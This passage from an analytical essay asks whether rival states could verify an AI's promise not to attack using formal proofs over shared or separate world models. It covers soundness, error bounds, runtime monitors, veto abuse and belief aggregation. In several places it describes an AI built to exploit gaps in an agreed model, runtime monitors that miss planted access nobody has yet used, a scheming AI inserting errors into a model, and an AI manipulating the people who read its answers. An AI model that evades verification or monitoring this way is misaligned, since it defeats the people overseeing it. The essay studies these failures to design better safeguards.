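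A safety case would be a poor substitute for an agreed model between hostile states. Someone has to judge whether the argument is convincing, and State B would have little reason to trust the judgement of State A's regulator. In contrast, anyone can run the simulated driver and get the same answer. It also works when nobody can see how the automated system makes decisions, which is becoming more common in cars. In October 2026 Japan proposed studying special requirements for systems in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision-making, partly because of their "black-box nature" (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

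### Which conditions would hold for military or cyber AI?

The table compares the conditions under which governments accepted these models with those for a promise that an AI will not attack.

| Condition | Acid rain | Sea-floor mining | Lane keeping | Promise not to attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable outputs | Sulphur in rain | Profits, once mining began | Crashes and braking | Power cuts, but not hidden access |
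| Trusted builder | Institute founded by both blocs | American university that answered delegates' questions | Japanese and European experts who published their parameters | Possible, but none exists |
| Data from the parties | Emissions and critical loads | Little, mostly engineering estimates | Manufacturers' test results and documents | Maps of vital systems |
| Cost of an error | Damaged lakes or wasted money | Lost revenue | Deaths on the road | Possibly war |
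| Use of the result | Setting future limits | Comparing offers | Approving products | Approving systems, and perhaps judging breaches |

A trusted builder looks like the easiest of these to provide. The superpowers founded IIASA during the Cold War, and the MIT case suggests that the builder can even come from one side if everyone can test the model. Two rivals could start with parts of the model that reveal little, such as the physics of a generic power grid.

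The need for data is a much greater obstacle. A country lost nothing by letting its neighbours study a map of its sensitive lakes, and sharing the map might lead them to cut their emissions further. A map showing which substations supply a military headquarters, however, would help a rival choose targets. Even a bare list of systems that the other side's AI must not enter would show what a state most wants to protect.

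The two states could check some promises by measurement. Both can see that a region has lost power, and the victim may be able to tell from its logs that someone entered a grid controller. But neither can easily observe access that nobody has used yet, so for that they would have no equivalent of the monitoring stations used to check predictions of acid rain.

The parties can tolerate less error when the stakes are higher. If the simulated driver brakes too late, regulators can change a parameter in the next amendment, but a model that wrongly clears a cyber agent might contribute to a war before anyone corrects it. The states could begin with systems whose failures they could survive, such as an AI that balances the load on a cross-border power line, and leave nuclear command for much later or exclude it.

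How the parties use the result may matter just as much. The tables behind RAINS showed whose sulphur fell on whom, and people called them "blame matrices", but the treaty used them to set future ceilings rather than to punish past pollution. When American officials used seismic models to accuse the Soviet Union of breaking a limit on nuclear tests, the models became part of the dispute. Checking an AI before deployment is more like approving a car. If the AI fails, its owner can change it and try again, and nobody has to accuse anyone of an attack.

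Checking a promise not to attack also raises a problem that hardly arose with acid rain. A state that knows the agreed model can design an AI to exploit its gaps, whereas wind carries sulphur the same way whatever a model contains. Volkswagen did something similar when it programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and to pollute far more on the road. The company knew exactly what the test measured, and a state that had helped to write the agreed model would know at least as much about its weaknesses.

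## Can any model of the world be accurate enough for the proof to count?

Every world model differs from the world somewhere, just as the emissions test that Volkswagen's engineers exploited differed from the road. For software and some well-understood machinery, engineers have made the difference small enough for proofs to be useful. Nobody has done this for politics or war, and the main defenders of guaranteed safe AI do not expect to. A promise not to attack falls between these cases, because an AI can break into a power grid using only software, but the consequences depend on people.

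### What a proof leaves out

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued that it would soon be feasible to build powerful AI that provably meets human requirements, and that no other path could guarantee control of it. Dickson (2024) replied in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world.

One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the landing software would not make it fail. The proof did not cover a short circuit, a defective transistor or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of it.

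A promise not to attack involves things that are harder to model than a landing, including human conduct. Dickson points out that someone might put a chatbot's answer in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so a modeller cannot tell whose mind to include. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, also argues that a model of physics is not enough, because AI's unforeseen effects are as much social as physical.

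Other people's software is also hard to model. In a comment under Dickson's essay, one reader imagines having to prove that a program will never trigger an undiscovered flaw in a database server somewhere on the internet, when a series of ordinary requests might be enough to do so. The prover would need the full code of that server and of everything else the program could reach. The same problem would arise for State A's AI with almost every computer in State B. In a war, the opponent would also hide its systems and change its behaviour once it learned what the model predicted.

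Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather list the threats and work out directly why each would or would not be a problem.

Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits are fundamental. Part of the case is a proof that even simplified forms of self-verification are NP-complete, meaning no known method solves every instance quickly. Omohundro has answered similar arguments by saying that engineers can design systems that are easy to verify, so they need not verify arbitrary ones. That is a good answer for systems built from scratch, but not for the database server, which someone else designed.

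### Accurate without being exact

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) accepts that no model is perfect but says that the proof does not need a perfect one. The model has to be sound, meaning that everything it states is true, but it can leave a great deal open. For example, a model that predicts a temperature below 50 degrees is accurate whether the temperature is 12 degrees or 49. A model that allows everything that can really happen, and usually more, is called a sound overapproximation.

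In the dispute over dangerous DNA, Dickson argues that the only way to predict precisely what a new virus will do is to simulate it in a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Ammann replies that a guarantee requires much less. The modeller would check every pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells, within a tiny patch of membrane, to see whether any could let the virus in. This cautious test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

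Ammann's test is much more manageable than a simulated body, although she says the wider defence she would build on it is beyond current capabilities. It also checks only for infection, and a sequence that cannot enter a human cell might still code for a toxin. Overapproximation makes the modelling easier only after someone has chosen a condition that covers the danger.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue, more generally, that an AI is most dangerous if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which it could do only in a world predictable enough to model. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a verifier has to account for every plan that might work and an attacker needs only one. The AI's knowledge may also be stored in weights that nobody can interpret. They argue more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at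 least makes those assumptions explicit.

### From black-box simulator to verified physics

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The last column applies their scale to the case where a rival state wants to check the model.

| Level | World model | What State B could examine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the AI's training | Test results |
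| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Its past predictions, but not its reasons |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models with probabilities | Whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists trust |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Every assumption |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics | The proofs, and the measurements they start from |
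| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | The proof alone |

Level 5 suits promises about outputs, such as never sending traffic to a listed address. Promises about effects need one of the levels below Level 5.

At Level 4, "sound abstraction" has an exact meaning. Let f move the real world forward by one step, let a translate a real state into the model's terms, and let g move the model forward by one step. The abstraction is sound if

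(f, then a) ⪯ (a, then g)

Here ⪯ means that the right-hand side allows everything on the left, so the model must already have listed as possible whatever the world does next.

Tegmark and Omohundro hope to reach this level in layers, much as physicists treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the computation to be immense. They also note that perfect physics would not show whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells that someone has to measure. Dickson thinks this point deserves more than a footnote, since collecting such data is often the hardest part of modelling. The map of about a millionth of a human brain that Google researchers finished in 2024 took up 1.4 petabytes. Ammann again answers that only exact predictions require complete data.

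One system can use different levels for different parts of its model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest rigorous models for a machine's sensors and weaker ones for its dealings with people. For two rival states, Level 3 looks like the realistic target for most of the model, because experts from both sides could at least read it and argue about each assumption.

### People as a list of possibilities

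An accurate model of a human being would itself be an artificial general intelligence, as Dalrymple and colleagues observe, and probably nobody could read it. They propose using nondeterminism for people in general, as the self-driving car's model does for pedestrians, which means listing possible actions without assigning probabilities.

Such a list can quickly make a model too cautious to use. In the fictional case of the relay server, State A's agent passed with a risk of 0.4% because a backup would usually take over. If a technician had to start the backup by hand, and the states could not agree on how often technicians do so, the verifier would have to assume that the technician does nothing. The risk would rise to 2%, the full chance that the server supports an essential service. This is over the 1% limit, so the agent would no longer be allowed to disable the server.

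A cautious government might welcome that result, but the model could also allow for an official in State B who sees the blocked traffic, panics and shuts down a hospital network. The harmless option of blocking traffic at State A's own gateway would then fail verification too. If the model includes enough human reactions like this, the agent can do nothing.

In a comment under Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations are feasible. His claim is too sweeping for models of machinery, but the problem is serious when a model has to include people. The states could shorten the list by agreeing that each is responsible for its own officials' reactions. The agent could then block the traffic, but only because the states had divided responsibility, and the model would be no more accurate.

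An AI might also manipulate the people who read its answers. Ammann suggests demanding a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or withhold it, which leaves it one bit of influence. This could work for a mathematical problem, but a general who asks for advice will usually have many acceptable options.

### How errors add up

A footnote by Dalrymple and colleagues gives a simple bound on the damage that model errors can do. Suppose a verifier has proved that an AI keeps its promise for n steps in the model, and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The chance that the model is right at the first step is at least 1 − ε. If it was right then, the chance that it is right at the second step is again at least 1 − ε, and so on. Multiplying these gives

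P(promise kept for n steps) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

For n = 1,000, the bound is about 37% when ε = 0.001 and about 99% when ε = 0.00001. An AI that acts once a second takes about 31.5 million steps a year, so a 99% guarantee for the year would need an ε of about 3 in 10 billion.

These figures are minimums, because a wrong model does not always lead to a broken promise. The multiplication also assumes that ε holds at each step, whatever happened before it. In practice, errors often cluster, as when one flood disables several substations.

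The chance that the model is wrong has to be added to any risk that the specification permits. Suppose the certificate allows a 1% chance of an attack. If the model has a 99% chance of being right throughout, the real risk could be about 2%. If that chance is 37%, the real risk could be as high as 64%, so the 1% limit gives very little assurance.

### Estimating the error when someone is looking for it

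Engineers can estimate ε under ordinary conditions by running the model alongside the real system and counting surprises. About 300,000 independent steps without a surprise would give 95% confidence that ε is below 0.00001. Measuring a power grid every second gives that many readings in three and a half days, but readings a second apart are far from independent.

Such counts are of little use against an adversary. Omohundro, replying to Dickson's essay, cited the world's five million bridges as evidence that engineering models can be reliable for a very long time. Another reader answered that someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could build one that did while following every design rule. The rules work because their users want the bridge to stand. Omohundro agreed that today's practice would not withstand powerful adversaries, and that test statistics do not protect against someone who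 searches for the rare failure.

If State A knows of a gap in the agreed model, its AI can go directly to that gap, however many uneventful steps came before. The states would then need to know the probability, q, that the model contains any gap an adversary can find and reach. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − q, and a shorter run does not necessarily raise that bound.

Two teams could investigate q by searching for gaps separately. Suppose the first team finds 20 gaps and the second finds 15, of which 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's gaps, so it probably found about half of all the gaps. That suggests a total of 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain. But this assumes that every gap is equally easy to find. Both teams are likely to miss the hardest gaps, so the true number is probably higher. State A would also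 have a motive to keep its best discoveries secret.

Omohundro would instead prove that no adversary in a specified class can break the system. The guarantee then depends on whether the real adversary belongs to that class, rather than on an estimate of ε. The Rowhammer attack shows how it might not. A program that repeatedly reads certain memory cells can flip bits in neighbouring cells that it has no permission to access. A proof about the software alone would miss this, because it assumes that memory keeps what the program wrote.

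### Monitors and short permits

Since nobody can be sure of ε, the proposals add defences in case the model is wrong. One is a runtime monitor that switches control to a backup when observations contradict the model. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if anyone really believed in the guarantee. This objection is mistaken because the guarantee depends on the model being right, and the monitor tests whether it is.

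A more serious weakness is that a monitor can react only to what it observes. Access that an AI has planted but nobody has used may produce no unusual readings. State A also controls most of the sensors.

The states could also authorise the AI for a short period and require a new verification before each renewal. With ε = 0.001, a ten-step permit has a bound of 99%, but a hundred of them in a row cover 1,000 steps, and the bound for the whole series is still 37%. Short permits therefore help only if the states use the pauses to find and correct errors in the model.

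Ammann describes the black-box simplex architecture, which needs proofs over only a few steps at a time. An advanced controller runs the system, with a simpler, trusted controller as backup. The verifier checks that the backup could still return the system to safety after the next two steps or so. If this check fails, the backup takes over immediately, so the verifier does not have to show that the advanced controller is always safe.

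This arrangement is sensible for a power grid, because engineers know what a safe state looks like. A military system may have no safe state. If State A's network defence shuts down whenever something unexpected happens, State B could trigger a shutdown and then attack. A fallback that blocks all traffic might cut off a hospital. Handing control to human operators is safer only if they have time to understand the situation. No backup can undo a missile launch, so a rule based on recovery would have to forbid the AI from launching missiles.

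### What engineers had verified by late 2026

The best results are for software and small, well-defined parts of machines. Ammann cites seL4, a formally verified core for operating systems, and HACMS, an American military research programme that showed formal methods were a feasible way to eliminate exploitable bugs. Both took a lot of expert work. Readers of Dickson's essay discussed ACAS X, a system that warns aircraft of collisions and is now in service in the United States. Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues verified part of it in 2015, assuming that aircraft respond correctly to its advice and have no mechanical faults.

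AI has since made the proofs much easier to produce. Tegmark (2025) reported in *Provably Safe AI* that the success rate of automatic verification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. When AI had to write both a program and its proof, it succeeded in 82% of cases in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but in 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Tegmark's team was applying the method to the messaging app Signal. By late 2026 AI was writing machine-checked proofs at scale, so the harder task now is to write a model and a specification worth using in a proof.

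In 2024, Dickson expected this imbalance and doubted that AI would help much with modelling until it was superintelligent. Ammann was more hopeful, and expected AI assistants to draft parts of a model, extract hypotheses from scientific papers and produce examples that expose missing assumptions. But she did not want AI to do all the modelling, because a mistaken or scheming system could build errors into the model. That risk would be greater between rivals, since each might suspect the other's AI of introducing gaps into the model.

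There is much less evidence on modelling than on proofs. Most of ARIA's theoretical work has been on languages for writing models. Its programme page describes the intended output as a "dissertation-length definition" of those languages, and its *Funded projects* includes work at the University of Kent on analysing programs that involve probability. Ammann's 2026 thesis describes progress in scale as moving from "toy examples and isolated lemmas" to verified systems that survive real-world change and attack. These are useful foundations, but they are far from a verified model of a national grid and the people who run it.

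A bet offers a modest test of whether proofs can extend to physical objects. In the comments on Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024), Hatfield-Dodds staked $10,000 against a supporter's $1,000 that nobody would produce a mechanical lock with a formal proof that it cannot be picked. To win, the supporter needs a verified design and at least three working copies by the end of 2026, and the lock must then resist expert attempts to pick it through 2027. A lock has only a few moving parts, so failure would be discouraging for anyone who hopes to model a city.

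### When the code is the model

Software is the most promising area because the system and its description can be almost the same thing. In one example from Dalrymple and colleagues, an AI translates a program from one language to another and proves that both versions behave the same way. The world model contains only the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do, because the code determines nearly everything else.

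Even here, the specification can be wrong. In another of their examples, an AI works out the purpose of an old program and writes a verified replacement. If it mistakes an old flaw for an intended feature, it will prove that the new program has the same flaw.

State B could use these methods to protect its own grid controllers, since it has their code. State A would find it much harder to prove that its AI cannot harm those controllers, because it has neither the code nor the right to see it. Verified defences would also protect State B against a rival that broke its promise, so they are worth building whether or not the states agree on a model. ARIA's shift towards cybersecurity fits this reasoning.

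The two states could still check a narrow promise not to enter listed systems with some of the rigour of a formal proof. State A might route all of its agent's traffic through a gateway that blocks connections to State B's registered controllers. Both states could read the gateway's code and check a proof that it blocks those connections, and the model would need to include little more than that code and the register. The model would not cover an attack through a contractor's network, but both states could see that omission when they read it.

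Social and military models have no code to start from. Ammann says the approach suits fields where the science is solid and chaos does not dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She considers it less suitable where outcomes depend on individuals whose choices do not average out. A million households switch on their kettles in a fairly predictable pattern, but a decision to retaliate may depend on one president, and there are too few past cases to estimate what that president will do. A certificate could reasonably cover whether State A's AI opened a circuit breaker, but not whether the resulting blackout would start a war.

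## Could each side keep its own model and still check the same AI?

Two states that cannot agree on one model can still check the same AI by requiring it to meet the specification under each of their models. State A's agent may then take an action only if the risk is within the limit under both models, so the states do not have to settle whose model is right. But either state can block the other's AI by submitting a model in which almost every action looks dangerous.

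### Running the check under both models

In the fictional relay server case, State A's agent can disable the server or block its traffic, and no action may carry more than a 1% risk of an attack. In State A's model, disabling the server carries a risk of at most 0.4%, the product of a 2% chance that the server supports an essential service and a 20% chance that no backup takes over.

State B's model, also fictional, has higher figures. It gives a 10% chance that the server supports an essential service and a chance of up to 30% that no backup takes over, so the risk is up to 3%. It also includes a clinic that reaches a laboratory in State A through the same server, so blocking the traffic carries a 0.2% risk.

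| Action | State A's model | State B's model | Worst case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the server | 0.4% | 3% | 3% | Forbidden |
| Block the traffic | 0% | 0.2% | 0.2% | Allowed |

The states still disagree about both actions, but they now know what the agent may do. If ψ gives the highest probability of an attack, the rule is

ψ(π, m) ≤ 0.01 for every m in M

where M is the set that contains both models. The definition by Dalrymple and colleagues leaves room for this, because a guarantee can rest on a single world model, a set of them or a probability distribution over them. In the ARIA thesis, Dalrymple asks for something similar, a guarantee that covers every member of an infinite family of plausible starting conditions.

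Two models can also be safer than one against a state that looks for gaps to exploit. Under the worst-case rule, a gap in State A's model helps State A only if State B's model has the same gap, and State B has a strong incentive to find gaps in its own model. The two models would still share some gaps, since engineers in both countries have read the same textbooks and may overlook the same obscure hardware fault.

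Even with separate models, the states would have to share a good deal. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) defines two parties' models as compatible if they have the same actions, observations and number of time steps. The parties may describe the hidden state of the world differently. To check the same AI, rival states also need one predicate that both can evaluate with their own models and one limit on the risk.

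Computer scientists have studied the mathematics of this rule for over a decade. In *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*, Raskin and Sankur (2014) posed the problem of finding a single controller that performs well in each of several environments, without knowing in advance which is real. The environments have the same states but different probabilities of moving between them.

Finding such a controller can take a lot of computation. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2023) reports that the smallest one may need memory that grows exponentially with the number of environments. If the memory doubled with each added model, adding two models would only quadruple it, but adding twenty would multiply it by about a million. Checking an existing AI is easier, because the verifier runs once for each model, using a certificate that State A supplies for that model.

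This research continued in 2025 and 2026. *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (2026) covers both options open to the states, giving each model a probability or requiring success under all of them. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) follows work by Bovy and colleagues on controllers that see only part of their environment. State A's agent is such a controller, because it sees traffic logs but not the hospital that may depend on the server.

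### Why an average does not settle the matter

Averaging the two figures would shift the states' argument from hospitals and backups to how much weight each model gets, which represents how far to trust each country's experts. With equal weights, the risk of disabling the server is 1.7%, so the AI must not disable it. If State A's model counts four times as much as State B's, the risk is 0.92%, and the AI is allowed to disable it. The result changes when State A's share of the weight passes about 77%. Counting the servers that support hospitals is easier than agreeing on that share.

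Averaging also rewards exaggeration. With the four-to-one weights, State B only has to raise its figure from 3% to just over 3.4% to get the action forbidden. State A could respond by lowering its own figure. Under the worst-case rule, only the higher figure counts, so State A gains nothing by understating a risk, but State B can still gain by overstating one.

A median would resist exaggeration better. Suppose a neutral institute writes a third model that puts the risk of disabling the server at 0.7%, and this is the middle of the three figures. The agent may then disable the server, and State B can raise its own figure to 50% without changing the result. But the institute's figure decides the result whenever it lies between the other two, and the states could find it nearly as hard to agree on the institute as on a model.

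### How a state could abuse the worst-case rule

Suppose State B raises its figure for blocking the traffic from 0.2% to 1.5%. Both of the agent's options for acting now fail the check. It may still do nothing, because the do-nothing baseline assigns inaction zero risk in any model. But if State B's own hackers are behind the intrusion, State B wants inaction, and it would have used the treaty to forbid State A from defending its network against them.

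Adding more models cannot fix this, because a new model can rule out more actions but cannot allow one that another model rules out. State A has the same power over State B's AI, which might deter abuse or might leave both states with AIs that are not allowed to do anything.

The states could require each model to apply to both sides' AIs. If State B submits a model in which blocking traffic is too risky, its own agent may not block traffic either. This would work best between countries that rely on similar systems, because a state with little AI of its own could object to everything without giving anything up.

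#### Scoring the models on their predictions

A state should find it harder to keep an alarming model in use if the model's predictions keep failing. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) supplies some of the mathematics. Each of several theories starts with a probability, and data raise or lower it. Suppose the verifier discards a theory once its probability falls below a threshold, α. One of the paper's results implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the verifier never discards the true theory, provided that

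α < δ × P(i\*)

Here P(i\*) is the starting probability of the true theory, and δ is the chance of error that the parties will accept.

If each state's model starts at 50% and the states accept a 5% chance of error, the threshold is just under 2.5%. They could therefore discard State B's model once the evidence made State A's more than 39 times as probable. With shutdown outcomes as the evidence, that would take 139 shutdowns in a row without a failure. State B's model predicts about four failures in that many, so State B would never agree to the test.

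Checking one of the steps in the forecast is much safer. The models differ on whether 2% or 10% of such servers support an essential service. If inspectors chose 44 servers at random and found none that did, the evidence would favour the 2% figure by more than 39 to 1. At 2%, the risk would be only 0.6%, even using State B's 30% chance that no backup takes over. The agent could then disable the server without the states having to settle their disagreement about backups.

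The paper also gives a softer bound, which keeps every theory but multiplies each one's predicted harm by its current probability. It then divides the result by δ × P(i\*), which makes the bound too loose for this case. Even if the evidence made State A's model almost certain, the bound on the risk would be about 16%.

Both results assume that the true theory is among those considered, but the states' models are more likely to be different simplifications, each wrong somewhere. State B also controls the servers, so it could move a clinic's bookings onto some of them before the inspection. And a model may predict ordinary traffic very well while giving a blocked connection a 2% chance of disabling a dam. If nothing like that has ever happened, there is no record to check that estimate against.

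#### Limiting what a state may submit

The states could require a causal path for every claimed risk rather than accept a number alone. State B would have to show how a blocked connection could affect the dam, with a probability and some evidence for each step. The states could also agree in advance on a range for common quantities, such as how often backups fail.

A set of reference actions would catch the crudest abuse. Both states would list actions that an AI must be able to take, such as restarting one of its own machines, and reject any model that forbids them. But State B could still write a model that permits everything on the list and forbids the other actions that State A's agent needs most.

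Strict limits would also exclude some honest warnings. State B may know that a particular server supports a military hospital but be unwilling to say so. Its model would then include a high risk estimate with no visible evidence, just as a dishonest model would.

#### Trading vetoes

State B might give up an objection in exchange for something else. Suppose State A promises to pay $100 million if disabling the server causes a failure. State A puts the chance of failure at 0.4%, so it expects the promise to cost $0.4 million on average. State B puts the chance at 3%, so it values the promise at $3 million. Both can gain from the deal because their estimates differ.

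Critch and Russell show that agreements between parties with different beliefs generally include such bets. In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 27, so both prefer the bet.

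Critch and Russell find that when one agent serves several parties, an efficient policy must give more weight over time to whichever party better predicted the agent's observations. They name treaties as one application. A treaty could apply this by giving State B's objections less weight each time its forecasts fail.

The result assumes that each party knows what the other believes. Rival states would hide their beliefs or misstate them to get a better price. A payment for failures would also give State B a reason to delay starting the hospital's backup.

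### What theory says about combining opinions

In economists' standard account, a person deciding under uncertainty should assign a probability to each possible event and a utility to each outcome, then choose the action with the highest expected utility. A group could try to do the same by combining its members' probabilities into one set and their utilities into another. For two states, the combined probabilities would be a merged world model, and the combined utilities would determine which risks are worth taking.

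Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, asked what such a procedure could look like if it met four conditions:

- The group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs.
- The group's values depend only on the members' values.
- The method for combining beliefs respects unanimity.
- The final choice is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other option is better for one member without being worse for another.

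They proved that only dictatorial methods of combining beliefs meet all four. With two states, such a method would use one state's model and ignore the other's.

*Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin, 1993) gives a related result for a single fixed set of opinions. If the group must be indifferent whenever all its members are, its probabilities and its utilities must both be weighted sums of the members'. When the members' beliefs and values differ enough, this leads to a form of dictatorship, and under a stricter unanimity condition there may be no solution. The difficulty can disappear if all members have the same beliefs or all have the same values, but rival states share neither.

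#### A duel that both sides want

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, argue that the unanimity condition is at fault. In their example, two gentlemen are considering a duel to the death. Each gives a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to having no duel and −5 to losing. If each is 85% sure that he will win, his expected utility from the duel is

0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.10

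This is above zero, so both want to fight. But averaging their beliefs gives each man a 50% chance of winning, and averaging their utilities gives −2 whoever wins. A group that used these averages would call off the duel even though both members want it, and most people would think that was right.

Gilboa and colleagues call this "spurious unanimity", since the men agree only because their beliefs contradict each other. They would require the group to follow its members' unanimous preference only when they also agree on the probabilities of the outcomes. They prove that this weaker condition holds exactly when the group's probabilities and utilities are both linear combinations of the members'. Averaging is therefore consistent, but the theorem does not fix the weights, so it gives no basis for choosing between equal weights, under which disabling the server is forbidden, and four-to-one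 weights, under which it is allowed.

Giving up full unanimity is a concession. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls the Pareto principle a building block of normative economics. Governments might find the concession even harder to accept, since a treaty normally gets its authority from their consent. Yet two governments could easily resemble the duellists. Each might accept a clause letting both sides' AIs retaliate instantly because each expects its own AI to win, and their agreement would be no evidence that the clause was safe.

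#### The formula matters as well as the weights

*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) adds the requirement that the group revise its beliefs correctly when new evidence arrives. Under mild further conditions, the group must still take an ordinary average of its members' values, but it must combine their beliefs geometrically, by raising each member's probabilities to the power of that member's weight, multiplying the results together, and rescaling them to add up to one.

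The choice of averaging method can decide the relay server case. Suppose State A's model has 60% of the weight, and the states combine their probabilities of "failure" and "no failure". An ordinary average gives a risk of 1.44%, which is over the limit, while a geometric average gives about 0.90%, which is under it. State A would presumably cite Dietrich's theorem because it supports the result State A wants.

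#### What applies to two states

All these results assume that each member has precise probabilities and utilities that the group knows. But a government contains ministries that disagree, and it may lie to a rival about its beliefs, so combining opinions is harder than in the theorems. The states therefore could not treat merging two world models as a neutral technical step and leave it to their engineers.

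However, the safety check has a smaller task than the groups in the theorems. It removes some actions and leaves State A to choose among the rest, so it doesn't need to merge the two states' probabilities or values. The worst-case rule therefore avoids the impossibility results, but it can still forbid an action that both states want. For example, if the intruder is also attacking State B, State B may gladly accept a 3% risk to be rid of the server. State B could then permit the action by signing a waiver, without having to falsify its model.

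A rival's beliefs and values are also hard to tell apart. Suppose State B wanted a risk limit of 0.1% but had to accept 1%. It could get much the same effect as the stricter limit by multiplying every risk in its model by ten. State A would see an alarming forecast and could not tell whether State B believed it or was trying to reopen the negotiation.

### When both models approve for contradictory reasons

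The worst-case rule has its own version of the duel. Suppose State A's agent wants to disable another server. The two models give these figures:

| | Server supports an essential service | No backup takes over | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A's model | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |
| State B's model | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |

The risk is within the limit under both models, so the agent may go ahead. But State A's model relies on the server being unused, and State B's relies on the backup. If State B is right about the server and State A is right about the backup, the risk is 25%.

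The verifier could guard against this by testing every combination of the disputed parts. Ten parts would give 1,024 combinations, and some may make no sense because the parts depend on one another. The check would also become more cautious, which would make the veto problem worse.

A less demanding safeguard follows the reasoning of Gilboa and colleagues. The states could count two approvals as agreement only if the models also roughly agree on the steps that lead to the result. Otherwise the agent would have to wait while people investigated the server. Waiting is practical for planned actions, but it may take too long when an agent has seconds to stop an intrusion.

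### A shared language in place of a shared model

To compare two models step by step, the states need to write them in a common form. ARIA's programme has aimed at this from the start. Dalrymple wanted it to develop a "meta-ontology", a framework in which people can write many different models, rather than fix a single ontology. An ontology is a list of the kinds of things in the world and how they relate. Differential equations are a familiar example of such a framework, since physicists who disagree about a force can still write their theories as equations and compare the predictions.

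Two rivals need to agree on much less to share a language than to share a model. They have to agree on what a statement means, but not on whether it is true. They could also share the parts of a model that neither disputes, such as the physics of a power line, and keep separate versions of the rest.

The programme treats models much as programmers treat code under version control, which records every change, lets people work on separate copies (called branches) and helps them merge the copies later. Dalrymple planned a distributed version-control system for world models and specifications, with people reviewing every change. Participants at a workshop in December 2023 asked whether the underlying mathematics could represent conflicting versions of the same data.

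Ammann develops this idea in the 2026 thesis. Ordinary version control compares text, so it might report only that line 412 differs. The planned system would compare what the models mean, and a merge conflict would identify the constraint that the two versions break when combined. For the relay server, it might report that State A has entered 2% and State B 10% for a proportion that can have only one value. The states would then know what to send inspectors to count. The system would also keep abandoned branches, so State A could see whether State B had raised its estimate just after learning what the agent was going to do.

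This feature suits parties who distrust each other. According to *Collaboration infrastructure for safeguarding AI*, a project page on the funding platform Manifund, the developers of the synchronisation software Automerge joined partly because Dalrymple recognised that working with untrusted peers requires version control and a history that people can review.

China and Russia were not among the countries that the programme mainly hoped to work with, and Dalrymple's August 2024 proposal for joint working groups on the language focused on the same countries. A language designed without China and Russia might lack something they need, or they might suspect that it does.

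#### Bargaining over the specification

ARIA assigned disagreements about acceptable risk to a separate line of work. In October 2024, it offered £3.4 million for research on the social side of the programme. One topic was "quantitative bargaining solutions" for irreconcilable differences in people's goals, risk tolerances and preferences. A bargaining solution is a rule for choosing among possible agreements. John Nash's well-known solution picks the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains compared with having no agreement.

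Suppose State A wants a loose limit on risk and State B wants a strict one. All the gains are fictional:

| Limit on risk | State A's gain | State B's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 1% | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 5% | 6 | 1 | 6 |

Nash's rule selects the 1% limit. The calculation relies on the gains each state reports, so it is open to the same kind of exaggeration as an average of models.

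This division of labour, in which experts review the model and stakeholders bargain over the specification, resembles the separation that Hylland and Zeckhauser studied, so it is not guaranteed to respect every preference the parties share. *Bayesian social aggregation, almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) still gives it some theoretical support. It describes forming collective beliefs as an epistemic problem and choosing collective values as an ethical one, and argues that there is no reason why one theorem should solve both.

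ARIA then funded six teams, with backgrounds including economics, law and philosophy. In May 2026, Ammann still listed combining preferences among the programme's open challenges, including when information about people's attitudes to risk is incomplete. In its call, ARIA asked for methods that serve a "multi-stakeholder notion of public good", which presupposes that the parties want some good in common. For two rivals, that common good might be little more than avoiding a war that neither intended.

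## Would disputes over the model replace disputes over the AI?

Some disputes would move from the AI to the model. This would help most where the states disagree about something they can measure. The United States and the Soviet Union argued for over a decade about a seismic correction that charges of cheating depended on. They resolved much of the argument in 1988 with two joint nuclear explosions. Disputes about the meaning of words such as "attack" have been harder to settle, because no experiment can show which reading is right.

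### Estimating a bomb's yield from far away

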